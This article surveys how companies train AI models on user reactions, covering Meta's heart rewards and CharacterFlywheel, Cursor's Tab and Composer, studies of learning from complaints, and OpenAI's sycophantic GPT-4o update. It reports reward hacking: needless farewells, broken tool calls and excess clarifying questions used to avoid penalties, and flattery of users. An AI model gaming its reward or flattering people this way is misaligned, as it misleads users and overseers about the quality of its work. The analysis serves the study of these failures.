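Users who are pleased with a whole conversation often put a heart reaction on the farewell. In Meta's training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, so the reward model learned to associate goodbyes with hearts.

Scoring farewells highly works well for predicting hearts on existing conversations, but it fails when the chatbot can decide when to say goodbye. If the chatbot writes four answers to a greeting and one of them wishes the user a wonderful day and signs off, the reward model may give that answer the highest score, and training would then make similar answers more likely. In one of the examples Meta published, the high-scoring reply to a user's greeting was a farewell.

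The aggressive version sometimes said "bye" turn after turn, most often when the user had typed gibberish or something as vague as "ok". A likely reason is that no answer to gibberish is much more helpful than another, so small differences in friendliness determine which one scores highest. Meta's three rewards also had separate sets of prompts, so on the prompts used to train for hearts, the reward did not directly penalise an unhelpful farewell. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high, but they did not test this.

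The paper reports visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version, because the moderate one did not repeat its goodbyes. But the moderate version said "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline, and both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. People are less likely to notice that a chatbot asks fewer questions about what they need than to notice a string of farewells.

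Goodbyes account for little of the increase in hearts. The aggressive version used "bye" in about two more responses per hundred than the baseline. If each of those responses got twice the average number of hearts, total hearts would rise by about 2%, but they rose by 28%. The brighter tone probably produced most of the rest. Han and colleagues do not report whether users of either version came back more often, so it is unclear whether people benefited more from the chatbot or just reacted to its cheerfulness.

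### One cycle of CharacterFlywheel

Another Meta team gave users' reactions a much smaller role in training. In March 2026, Nie and colleagues described CharacterFlywheel, the process for developing the model behind the AI characters that people can create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta made 15 versions of the model between March 2024 and March 2025, and opened the product to the public in July 2024, after version 7. From then on, a typical cycle went as follows.

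1. Meta releases a model and records conversations with it. Contractors and staff also talk to it through an internal site.
2. Software removes conversations that fail privacy or safety checks, then thins out near-duplicates. It also adjusts the mix, so that no character supplies more than 3% of the conversations and at least 10% of them are at their first turn.
3. Annotators read a conversation, or hold one themselves, and choose the more engaging of two replies. They also flag needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite bad replies.
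4. The team trains its main reward model on the annotators' choices. It trains separate user signal models to predict reactions such as a thumbs-up.
5. Several models write candidate replies to prompts from recent traffic. The team keeps the best reply to each prompt if its score is high enough, and trains a new model to imitate these replies. This is called rejection sampling.
6. A small set of preference pairs corrects urgent problems of safety and style. Reinforcement learning then raises the score from the annotators' reward model.
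7. The team tests the new model on standard benchmarks and compares its answers with the old model's. If the results are good enough, a seven-day A/B test begins, usually with 10% of traffic in each group.

Users contribute prompts in steps 1 and 5 and reactions in step 4, and they evaluate the finished model in step 7. Annotators provide the main reward.

Meta needed new labels from annotators in each cycle because the product and its conversations were changing. A reward model trained on labels collected up to September 2024 matched 72.5% of annotators' choices in the latest batch it had trained on, but only 56% to 58% in the next three batches. Each time the team added a new batch to the training data, accuracy on that batch rose to between 72% and 74%.

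A reward model trained on single labels performed about as well as one trained on unanimous labels. A different kind of reward model, which reads both answers together, gave a similar result. A company can therefore save money by paying for one opinion per pair in its training data and three only in its test set. Nie and colleagues warn that factual tasks may need stricter agreement, because engagement is a matter of taste.

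### What the launches achieved

Meta judged each launch by two measures. Engagement breadth is the average share of the test period in which users were active. Engagement depth is the average amount of use among people who used the product at all. If the company counts active days and messages sent, then

breadth = average over all users of (days active / days in the test)

depth = total messages sent / number of users who sent at least one

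Suppose four people can use a chatbot for a week. One uses it every day and sends 60 messages, another uses it on three days and sends 20, and two never open it. Breadth is (7/7 + 3/7 + 0 + 0) / 4, or 36%, and depth is 80 / 2, or 40 messages. If a better model leads one of the inactive users to send ten messages on a single day, breadth rises to 39% but depth falls to 30. Either measure can mislead on its own. Depth, for example, can drop when nobody uses the product less, and it can rise because casual users have left.

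The table shows how each public version changed both measures compared with the model it was meant to replace. The win rates measure how often the annotators' reward model preferred the new model's answers to the old one's, on prompts from the public and from Meta's internal site.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, public prompts | Win rate, internal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
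| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues report that seven of the eight launches were positive. This is true of breadth and depth separately, but breadth fell with version 8 and depth fell with version 12, so only six launches improved both. Some of the gains are small enough to be due to chance. Five launches clearly improved breadth, five clearly improved depth, and four clearly improved both.

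New features account for part of the improvement. Version 9's 1.7% gain in breadth came entirely from image generation on request, which that version introduced. Version 10 could send images without being asked, which the team calls the main driver of engagement in that release. The later gains are better evidence for the training process, but the tests compared whole models, so they cannot separate the effect of user data from that of new annotations or better algorithms.

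One experiment isolated a benefit of user data by training two models from the same starting point, one on prompts from the latest model's traffic and the other on prompts from earlier versions' traffic. The model trained on fresh prompts had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. Each prompt was an unfinished conversation that included the chatbot's own earlier replies. A model trained on old prompts therefore learns to continue conversations it would no longer have, because earlier versions wrote those replies. This is some of the best evidence that having a product in daily use is an advantage, and it required no ratings.

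Fresh prompts also have a drawback, because models copy the style of the conversation so far, including its flaws. The team removed every emoji from the text that the reward model scored, so that emojis could not earn a reward. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. Meta now cleans up the conversations before training on them.

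Optimising for conversation may also have weakened other skills. Version 7 scored 50.5% on MATH, a set of competition problems, while the Llama model it came from scored 68.0%. On MBPP, a test of basic programming, version 7 scored 66.6% and the Llama model scored 86.0%. Meta finished version 7 a week before the public launch, so training on the product's public traffic did not cause these losses. By version 14, the MATH score had risen to 58.7%, but the MBPP score had fallen further, to 55.8%. Training on public traffic might have contributed to that later drop, as might any other change between versions.

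### The failure of version 12

On public prompts, the reward model scored version 12's answers higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, the highest figure of any release. But when Meta gave it to users, breadth did not change and depth fell by 2.9%.

The team thinks training had pushed the model towards kinds of answer that the reward model had little information about, so its high scores there were unreliable. The new model's win rate of only 43.7% on the internal prompts had been a warning sign. If version 12 had really been better, it should have done reasonably well on both sets of prompts.

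Meta responded with a rule that win rates should stay below 65%, ideally near 60%. Its own results give this rule little support, since versions 11 and 14 reached 66.5% and 68.1% and were among the most successful launches. The gap between the two win rates is a more promising warning sign. It was 27 points for version 12 and no more than 11 for any other public version. There has been only one failure, so neither the rule nor the warning sign has been tested much.

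That reward model had learned from annotators, so overfitting is not peculiar to user reactions. Nie and colleagues still cite version 12 as one reason for keeping user signal models out of reinforcement learning. They don't say exactly what part those models played in training version 12, so its failure is weak evidence against user reactions in particular. The biases they found in the signals are a stronger argument against using them.

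### Four biases in users' reactions

Users often give no thumbs-up when a chatbot asks a clarifying question, then give one to the final answer. The question gets no credit, even if it made that answer possible. A model trained to get thumbs-up ratings will therefore learn to give a long answer immediately instead of asking a short question that would have led to a better one. Nie and colleagues call this delayed feedback.

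They also found that users tend to give a thumbs-up, like a heart, at the end of a conversation, when both sides are exchanging thanks and compliments, so the signal rewards flattery. The team connects this bias to the sycophancy that led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o.

The share of positive reactions also varies by activity. It differs greatly between romantic role-play and image generation, for instance, so a reward model can predict many reactions from the activity alone.

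The last bias comes from the earlier conversation. A user who already sounds delighted is likely to give a thumbs-up whatever the chatbot says next. The team found that its models relied too much on the user's previous mood and too little on the reply they were supposed to evaluate.

These biases do damage in different ways. The first two favour particular kinds of reply, so a model can exploit them by asking fewer questions and giving more compliments. The activity and the user's mood shift the scores of all candidate replies to a given prompt by nearly the same amount, so their effect mostly cancels out when training compares those candidates. But this may leave little to distinguish the candidates. A reward model may predict reactions accurately across millions of conversations and still be close to useless for choosing between two replies in the same one. Accuracy on past reactions, such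 as the 85% that Han and colleagues report, can't rule this out.

Meta therefore used the signals only to help rank candidate replies for rejection sampling. Of the five signals it had tested, it kept the predicted chance of a thumbs-up and the predicted chance that the user would continue the conversation. In a small study, these had mostly agreed with the annotators' reward model about which models were better. That agreement is reassuring, but it also suggests the reactions added little new information. Nie and colleagues do not report a version trained without these signals, so their contribution is unknown.

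### Selecting answers and training on the score

Ranking answers with a reward model limits the harm a bad reward can do. If a model would write a needless goodbye once in 1,000 answers, choosing the highest-scoring of four answers can raise the rate to at most about four in 1,000, even if the reward model always picks the goodbye. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update makes the rewarded answer more common in the next round. Ranking becomes riskier when a company repeatedly trains on the chosen answers, as Han and colleagues did over thousands of steps, because each round starts from a model that writes needless goodbyes more often.

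The Chinese video platform Kuaishou reached a similar decision about its notifications. For *PushGen* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025), the company showed small groups of users different notifications for the same video and trained a reward model to predict which would get more clicks. Using the model to choose among machine-written candidates raised the click rate by 14% on the notifications it replaced. The team also tried reinforcement learning but did not deploy it. People click on celebrities' names and specific numbers, so a model rewarded for clicks may add them even when they are not in the video.

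Slingshot AI, which makes a mental-health chatbot called Ash, tested the effects of using different user behaviours as the reward. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict 39 measures of what users do next, then used it to choose among candidate replies in simulated conversations. A separate model estimated whether each simulated user would return.

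Rewarding return visits directly raised predicted retention by only 0.8 percentage points. One reply rarely has much influence on whether someone comes back days later, so the reward barely distinguished between candidate replies. Rewarding users' agreement raised predicted retention by 1.5 points, nearly as much as a balanced mixture of 26 signals, so a company that looked only at retention would have seen almost no difference between the two chatbots. But with the agreement reward, the simulated users also wrote shorter messages and mentioned less distress, which the team interprets as people confiding less. Rewarding long messages drew out more distress and rumination, while predicted retention fell.

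Slingshot trained a model on preference pairs chosen with the balanced reward and tested it on real users, about 6,700 in each group. Retention after seven days rose by 2.6 percentage points, and users expressed more appreciation and more insight into their problems. The company did not release the versions trained on a single signal because it considered them unsafe for vulnerable users, so the evidence against them comes only from simulation. Combining signals made the reward harder to exploit, but it could still be exploited. When Zhu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to the balanced reward, also in simulation, replies grew from 116 words to 253 without adding much content.

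Meta's two projects fit this pattern. A model trained on heart reactions can predict them well, and training a chatbot on that model's scores increases them. Neither project shows that reactions can serve as the only goal. Han and colleagues kept most of the weight on annotators' judgements and still got needless goodbyes in the chatbot's replies, while Nie and colleagues removed reactions from reinforcement learning. The clearest gain in the CharacterFlywheel experiments came from fresh conversations, which add to a free product's worth to a company even if users never react to a reply.

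## Training on what users do next

Few users rate responses with a heart or a thumb, but programmers must accept or ignore each suggested line of code to keep working. Their choice can be a better label than a rating because it concerns the task itself, and they make it for every suggestion with no extra effort. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI models, has described two systems that learn from this kind of behaviour.

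### Cursor Tab

Tab, the model behind Cursor's autocomplete, predicts a programmer's next edit whenever they type a character or move the cursor. The editor may show the prediction as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain reported in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handled over 400 million requests a day. Many requests produce no suggestion, but if only one in a hundred did, Cursor would still record whether programmers accepted each of four million suggestions a day.

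A wrong suggestion interrupts the programmer, so a coding assistant also needs a way to determine when to show nothing. In 2022, GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, used a separate filter for this. The filter scored each situation on 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and blocked the suggestion if the score was below 15%. Cursor wanted the Tab model itself to determine when to make no suggestion.

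Jackson and colleagues explain their approach with a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is above zero only when p is more than 0.25. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.15, so the model should show it. At a 10% chance the average is −0.15, and showing nothing is better. The same method works for any threshold t, with a reward of 1 − t for an acceptance and −t for a rejection. Choosing 25% means deciding that one useful suggestion makes up for three unwanted ones. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether the model can jump to other places in the code and suggest more.

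Cursor trains the model with a policy gradient, a standard method in reinforcement learning. The model chooses partly at random, so in similar situations it sometimes shows a suggestion and sometimes doesn't. Training then makes each choice more probable if its reward was positive and less probable if it was negative. The adjustment to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, follows the average of

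reward × gradient of log(probability of the choice)

The gradient is the direction in which to change the weights to make the choice more probable. Training doesn't require an estimate of how likely users are to accept a suggestion. Suggestions that users accept less than a quarter of the time earn a negative reward on average, so the model learns to make them less often.

The formula holds only for on-policy data, so Cursor has to release each new version and collect fresh data before the next training step. In 2025, releasing a version and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours.

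The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. This implies that the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and that the benefit was fewer interruptions. If users had previously accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions (Cursor does not give the real rate), they would now see 79, accept about 30 and reject 49 instead of 70. A perfect filter that removed 21 unwanted suggestions from every 100 would have raised the acceptance rate by 27%, almost as much. Real filters also remove some good suggestions, so the training may well have beaten Copilot's method, but Cursor does not report a comparison.

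### A new Composer every five hours

Composer is Cursor's model for larger jobs, an agent that searches a program's files, edits them and runs commands. Cursor trains it mainly on simulated coding sessions. A simulation can reproduce the programmer's computer fairly well, but Jackson, Trapani and colleagues consider the programmer much harder to simulate. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), they describe how Cursor also trains the model on real sessions.

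Cursor releases a version of Composer and collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from its sessions with users. Software converts the users' responses into rewards, which Cursor uses to adjust the model's weights. Cursor then runs coding tests to check whether the new version has unexpectedly become worse, and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours, so the data are almost entirely on-policy, meaning they come from the same version of the model that is being trained. The rewards are still so noisy that each update needs a large batch of sessions.

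In an A/B test with Composer 1.5, this training increased the share of the agent's edits that stayed in users' code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. If these are relative changes and 10% of responses drew a complaint before, about 9.7% would afterwards. Cursor doesn't give starting rates or margins of error, or say how long an edit had to remain to count as kept. Response times also fell by 10.3%, so some users may have complained less because they waited less. Part of the reward depends on the model's edits, so the kept-edit figure may partly measure what Cursor trained the model to do. A count of later bugs would be more independent evidence.

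### Two ways around the reward

Composer acts through tool calls, which are formatted instructions to do things like read a file or run a command. Sometimes it writes a broken call, which the software cannot carry out, and Cursor at first discarded these examples from the training data. On tasks where the model usually failed, genuine attempts received negative rewards, so training made them less probable. Broken calls received no penalty and became more probable by comparison, until Composer was producing them on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples.

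Composer could also avoid penalties by asking clarifying questions. Cursor wants it to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward could not penalise it for code it had not written, so asking was safer than making a risky edit even when the request was clear. Nothing in the reward limited how often it asked, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Staff noticed this in their monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the share, but they have not published the new formula. Neither Cursor's original reward nor Meta's reward for hearts measured whether a question was necessary, and Meta's had the opposite effect, roughly halving the number of follow-up questions.

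Tab's reward also gives zero for doing nothing, which suits an autocomplete tool because making no suggestion is often the best choice. An agent with a job to do could exploit the same rule by not doing the job.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is more likely to be caught in real use, because people trying to finish their work will object, whereas a simulation records a higher score. They treat each hack as a bug report. The case of the clarifying questions supports this argument only in part. More training on users' responses would have made the problem worse, because the fault was in how Cursor turned those responses into rewards. Staff found the problem by watching a separate measure.

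### How much of Composer comes from its users

Live training is a small part of how Cursor builds the model. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company started from Kimi K2.5, a model with about a trillion parameters, and trained it further on a large body of text, mostly code. It then applied reinforcement learning in simulated sessions.

In a simulation, the model can attempt the same task many times, so each attempt can be compared with the average. A reward of 0.4 is good if 16 attempts average 0.2, but poor if they average 0.7. A real user normally sees a single attempt, so a low reward may mean either bad work or a hard task. Failures with real users also do more harm, because they annoy a customer instead of just wasting some computing time.

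In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's research lead Federico Cassano calls learning from live use "pretty inefficient". He points out that it cannot create a model from scratch, because nobody gives feedback on a model too bad to use. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which provided computing infrastructure for the training, calls it the "cherry on top".

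Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, as for Composer 2. An agent makes some of these tasks by deleting a feature from a program that has a large set of tests. Cursor evidently finds synthetic tasks worth making even though it has a huge supply of real coding sessions.

### Feedback in the next message

In a chatbot, the closest equivalent to a kept edit is often the user's next message. *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) describes a chatbot, built before ChatGPT existed, that learned from such messages. It estimated how satisfied the other person was. When a conversation seemed to be going well, the chatbot learned to imitate the person's replies. When it seemed to have made a mistake, it asked for feedback and learned to predict that feedback.

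Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, looked for feedback that users gave without being asked. One author read 223 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection, and found 101 pieces of feedback in 77 of the conversations. Only nine pieces were positive. The team then used a language model to search the whole collection. On the hand-labelled conversations, the model flagged 134 passages, 58 of them correctly, and missed the other 43 pieces of feedback. Across the collection it flagged 173,859 examples, about 15 negative for each positive one. At the same error rate, only about 75,000 of those examples would be genuine.

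The researchers trained a version of Mistral 7B that had not been through post-training on about 8,400 answers that users had apparently praised. GPT-4, acting as a judge, preferred the trained model to the original 78% of the time. Training on the same number of randomly chosen chats instead gave a rate of 75%. With two other automatic judges, the gap between training on praised answers and training on random chats was four and six points. Almost any reasonable conversation helps turn a text predictor into an assistant, so users' praise explains little of the improvement. Further training with complaints as negative examples raised the rate with GPT-4 as judge only from 78% to 79%.

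### Whether the complaint helps

Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of users' complaints improves training. They took conversations in which a user had complained and prompted GPT-4o-mini to write a new answer, either with the complaint included or from the original request alone. They then trained two smaller models to imitate the new answers.

The table shows their results for conversations from WildChat. MT-Bench is a set of 80 short, two-part questions, and WildBench has longer, harder requests from real users. Higher scores are better on both.

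| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna-7B | MT-Bench, Mistral-7B | WildBench, Vicuna-7B | WildBench, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random conversations, new answers | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Complaints, new answers written without them | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Complaints, new answers written with them | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

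Using the complaint helped on the short questions and hurt on the harder ones, where Vicuna ended up below its starting score. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already explicit, and that models trained on complaints learn to guess at unstated wishes instead of following instructions. For example, if someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the training example pairs the original request, which did not mention veganism, with a vegan recipe.

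That recipe example comes from *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), a reply to the study. The team used a model to sort complaints from real conversations, and it classified only 47.9% as applying to everyone who asked the same question. The team kept those complaints and had two models revise 1,000 answers. Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed it in 53% and 26%.

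The team blames earlier disappointing results on using language models as judges. They took cases where only the revision written with access to the complaint had fixed the problem, and asked a stronger model which revision was better. It chose the corrected one in only 34% of Gemini's cases and 54% of Qwen's; some of the rest were ties. The judge had the original request but not the complaint, so it had to detect the problem on its own.

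This is a good reason to distrust such comparisons, including those of Liu and colleagues, but it does not show that training on complaints works. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested revisions but did not train a model on them. Their software for judging whether a revision had fixed the problem agreed poorly with human annotators on real conversations, with a kappa of 0.24.

Their experiment with deliberately inserted errors is more reliable, because the same check reached a kappa of 0.81 there. Complaints raised the share of errors fixed from 86% to 96% for Gemini and from 43% to 78% for Qwen. However, the model that inserted each error also wrote the complaint about it, so these simulated users always knew exactly what was wrong. The experiment shows that accurate complaints are useful, especially to a weaker model, but real users' complaints may be poorer.

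### Learning whose preference it is

A company can keep complaints that reflect personal taste in its training data if it also gives the model information about the user. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), Jin, Xu and colleagues, mostly at Meta, used a language model to summarise each WildChat user's preferences from earlier conversations. The summary, which they call a persona, might record that someone likes statistics and concrete evidence. They classified 26.5% of users' messages as renewed attempts with feedback and 1.25% as praise. After the fifth turn of a conversation, the share of renewed attempts with feedback was 83%.

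The team tried two designs, both based on Llama 3.1 8B. In one, the model rewrites an answer based on the user's complaint, and the rewrite and the original form a preference pair. In the other, which doesn't need complaints, the model writes 64 answers to a request, and a reward model scores them with access to the persona. The best and worst answers then form a pair. The team trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

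The table's middle column shows how often OpenAI's o3 model, taking the user's history into account, preferred the new answer to ChatGPT's original. AlpacaEval 2.0 is a general test of following instructions, and its scores here correct for answer length.

| Training | Win rate on users' conversations | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| Rewrites without the complaint | 46.3% | 34.7% |
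| Rewrites with the complaint | 52.0% | 35.2% |
| Reward model without personas | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| Reward model with personas | 51.3% | 77.9% |

Rewriting without the complaint produced 13.8 of the 19.5 points gained on users' conversations. Including the complaint added the other 5.7 points, but it added only half a point on the general test. Personas had a similarly uneven effect, so users' histories seem most useful for fitting answers to individuals. When ten people compared answers themselves, they preferred the two trained models to the starting model in 73% and 74% of cases.

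The data also needed heavy filtering. Training on rewrites gained 23.4 points on users' conversations when the team used separate reward models to remove poor examples, but only 2.5 points when it did not. Variety mattered too, since data from 1,268 users produced better results than about the same amount from ten.

Jin and colleagues also report that feedback raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. That experiment used simulated users, who pointed out errors that human annotators had already located. Real users may not know which step of a proof is wrong.

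### Reading the reply word by word

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train on follow-up messages without labelling them or using a reward model. The model calculates the probability of each token in an answer twice, once from the conversation up to that point and once with the user's next message added as a hint. The signal for each token is

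log(probability with the next message / probability without it)

Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets a "yes" followed by an explanation, and complains about the extra words. When the complaint is added to the model's context, the model still assigns a high probability to "yes" but not to the explanation. If the probability of the explanation's first word drops from 0.5 to 0.05, the signal is log(0.1), or about −2.3, and training makes that word less likely after similar requests. If the user changes the subject instead of complaining, the probabilities should barely change, so the method doesn't need a classifier to find the complaints.

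The team trained several models on 14,000 conversations from WildChat. Qwen3-8B improved slightly on all five benchmarks. For example, its AlpacaEval score rose from 49.3 to 51.9, and its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge, rose from 62.5 to 63.3. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on a set of hard math and coding prompts. These are respectable results, given that the conversations came from older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and included no ratings. But the method does not separate personal preferences from general faults, so one person's request for a vegan recipe could influence answers to everyone else.

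Follow-up messages can also serve as training data for the reward model itself. *WildReward* describes reward models with 4 and 8 billion parameters that were trained on such messages and matched or beat conventional reward models, including some with 70 billion. The WildReward models were particularly good at recognising correct answers, whereas Meta's model of heart reactions was poor at this. A likely reason is that people complain about a wrong answer when they notice it, while a heart mostly reflects the answer's tone.

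### When users cannot see the result

When a user keeps an edit, it shows only that they had not found a reason to remove it. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in billing code that affects only the last day of the month. The programmer looks at the edit, sees that the program runs, and keeps the change. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so training will reward the edit as a success long before the first wrong invoice goes out.

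*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) simulated what can happen when a model trains on failures mistaken for successes. A very small model attempted 30 tasks a day in an artificial online shop. Each night it trained on the attempts that had pleased the simulated customers, as judged by a second model that read their reactions. When the small model trained on true outcomes instead, its score rose from 13 to about 62 out of 100 within a week. When it relied on the second model's judgments, its score fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night in three of five runs. In each of those three runs, it had trained on one to three failed attempts after which the customer politely thanked it for trying and left.

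Kongsilp then built a stricter reader that accepted only clear verdicts on the result. Four of five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, but they had few examples to learn from and fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60. In a separate test of customer service, customers could not check whether the agent had changed a booking or an order. The strict reader interpreted their reactions correctly, but in 80% of the attempts it selected for training, the agent had failed and the customer had thanked it.

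A large product would probably not collapse after a few bad examples, since it averages over far more data. But to catch errors that most users overlook, a company needs another check, such as running automatic tests or checking later whether the code failed.

Longer agent tasks may make users' verdicts more informative. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for hours, after which the user can judge a complete result instead of a single edit. But an agent that reports every five hours gets a sixtieth as many verdicts per hour of work as one that reports every five minutes. By the noise formula, cutting the error rate from 30% to 10% would make each verdict about as informative as four of the old ones, which would make up for only a small part of the loss.

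Each verdict also covers more actions, so it is harder to tell which ones caused a success or failure. Cassano expects Cursor to need more time between updates as tasks get longer. For Composer 2.5, Cursor used written feedback on individual turns and adjusted the model's probabilities only for those turns. This makes the correction more precise, but someone or something must first find the turn that went wrong, and a user who sees only the finished program may not be able to.

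## Where users' approval misleads

Users sometimes approve of work they would reject if they knew more, as when a programmer keeps a faulty edit. Most misplaced approval is probably a sincere mistake of this kind. A model can also learn to win approval by manipulating people, and some users may fake approval to change what the model tells everyone else. The best-documented failure involved sincere approval and occurred in a product that 500 million people used each week.

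### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes a user who jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and was told that it had potential. Complaints spread over the weekend. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

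The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory of past conversations and more recent data. In one of these changes, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards it already used in reinforcement learning.

OpenAI knows what it changed and what its tests found, but it is less sure why the model became sycophantic. In its account of 2 May, its "early assessment" was that the changes had together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought user feedback had probably amplified the problem, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. The account doesn't include the weights of the rewards or an experiment that removes one change at a time, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the thumbs ratings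 contributed.

A reward can lose influence even if nobody alters it. Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, and each of three new changes shifts the total by 0.4 points towards flattery. With all three changes, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points and training makes it more common. OpenAI usually tests such changes separately before combining them, and in this example each separate test would have shown the honest answer still ahead by 0.6 points.

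### How the update passed its tests

Before a release, OpenAI ran automatic tests of ability and behaviour, safety tests, hands-on checks by expert staff and an A/B test. The results of the automatic tests looked good. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although researchers at the company were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. According to their report, engineers made many candidate versions and narrowed them down to a handful with high scores for intelligence and safety. Four employees said that in A/B tests, users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too inclined to prolong conversations and gave too much praise. OpenAI launched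 it anyway and has since said that it did so because of the positive signals from users.

The two accounts differ about what the testers had noticed. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, though some felt the model was slightly off. Three employees told the Times that the tone team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. If they are right, OpenAI overruled a specific warning, not just a vague unease.

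User data therefore influenced the update twice, first as a reward in training and then as the reason to launch. The launch data could not correct errors from the training reward, because both measured whether people liked the answers. If flattery earns more thumbs-up, a model trained on those ratings will flatter more, and the extra thumbs-up will register as an improvement in an A/B test. A useful check has to measure something else, such as whether the model praises a bad business plan as warmly as a good one.

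Users did discover the problem, but through public complaints instead of ratings. This is probably because someone who is told their idea is brilliant can't see that everyone else is hearing the same thing until people post their conversations online and compare them.

OpenAI responded by promising to treat problems with personality, deception and reliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results are good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. The first three measures address the failure directly. Volunteer testing is weaker, because people who volunteer to test a chatbot may like it more than most users do.

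### User signals after the rollback

The restored version, called GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote publicly that the last couple of updates had made the model too flattering. OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's improvements in math, science and coding. GG came before the thumbs reward was added in April, so that reward cannot explain GG's sycophancy.

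Users' side-by-side choices between answers may also have contributed. ChatGPT offered users these choices millions of times a day, and people who worked on GPT-4o told the Wall Street Journal that the model had learned from them (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*). OpenAI called this method "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. Early versions trained heavily with it improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did very well on LM Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two answers. Some employees warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe.

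If only one of two answers flatters the user, a side-by-side choice will favour flattery just as a thumbs-up does.

Altman's December memo told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". OpenAI told the Journal that it balances user feedback with expert review and extensive testing, and that it had adjusted its training to stop user feedback from having too much influence. The company has good reason to keep using the data, since one person who worked on GPT-4o described the effect on daily users as a "'wow' bump".

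Some users also resisted a less agreeable model. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, complaints filled an online forum for ChatGPT users, and OpenAI promised within days to bring the old model back. According to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, some people had lost a way of working and others felt they had lost a companion, so they weren't only asking for flattery. In October, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo with a target of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

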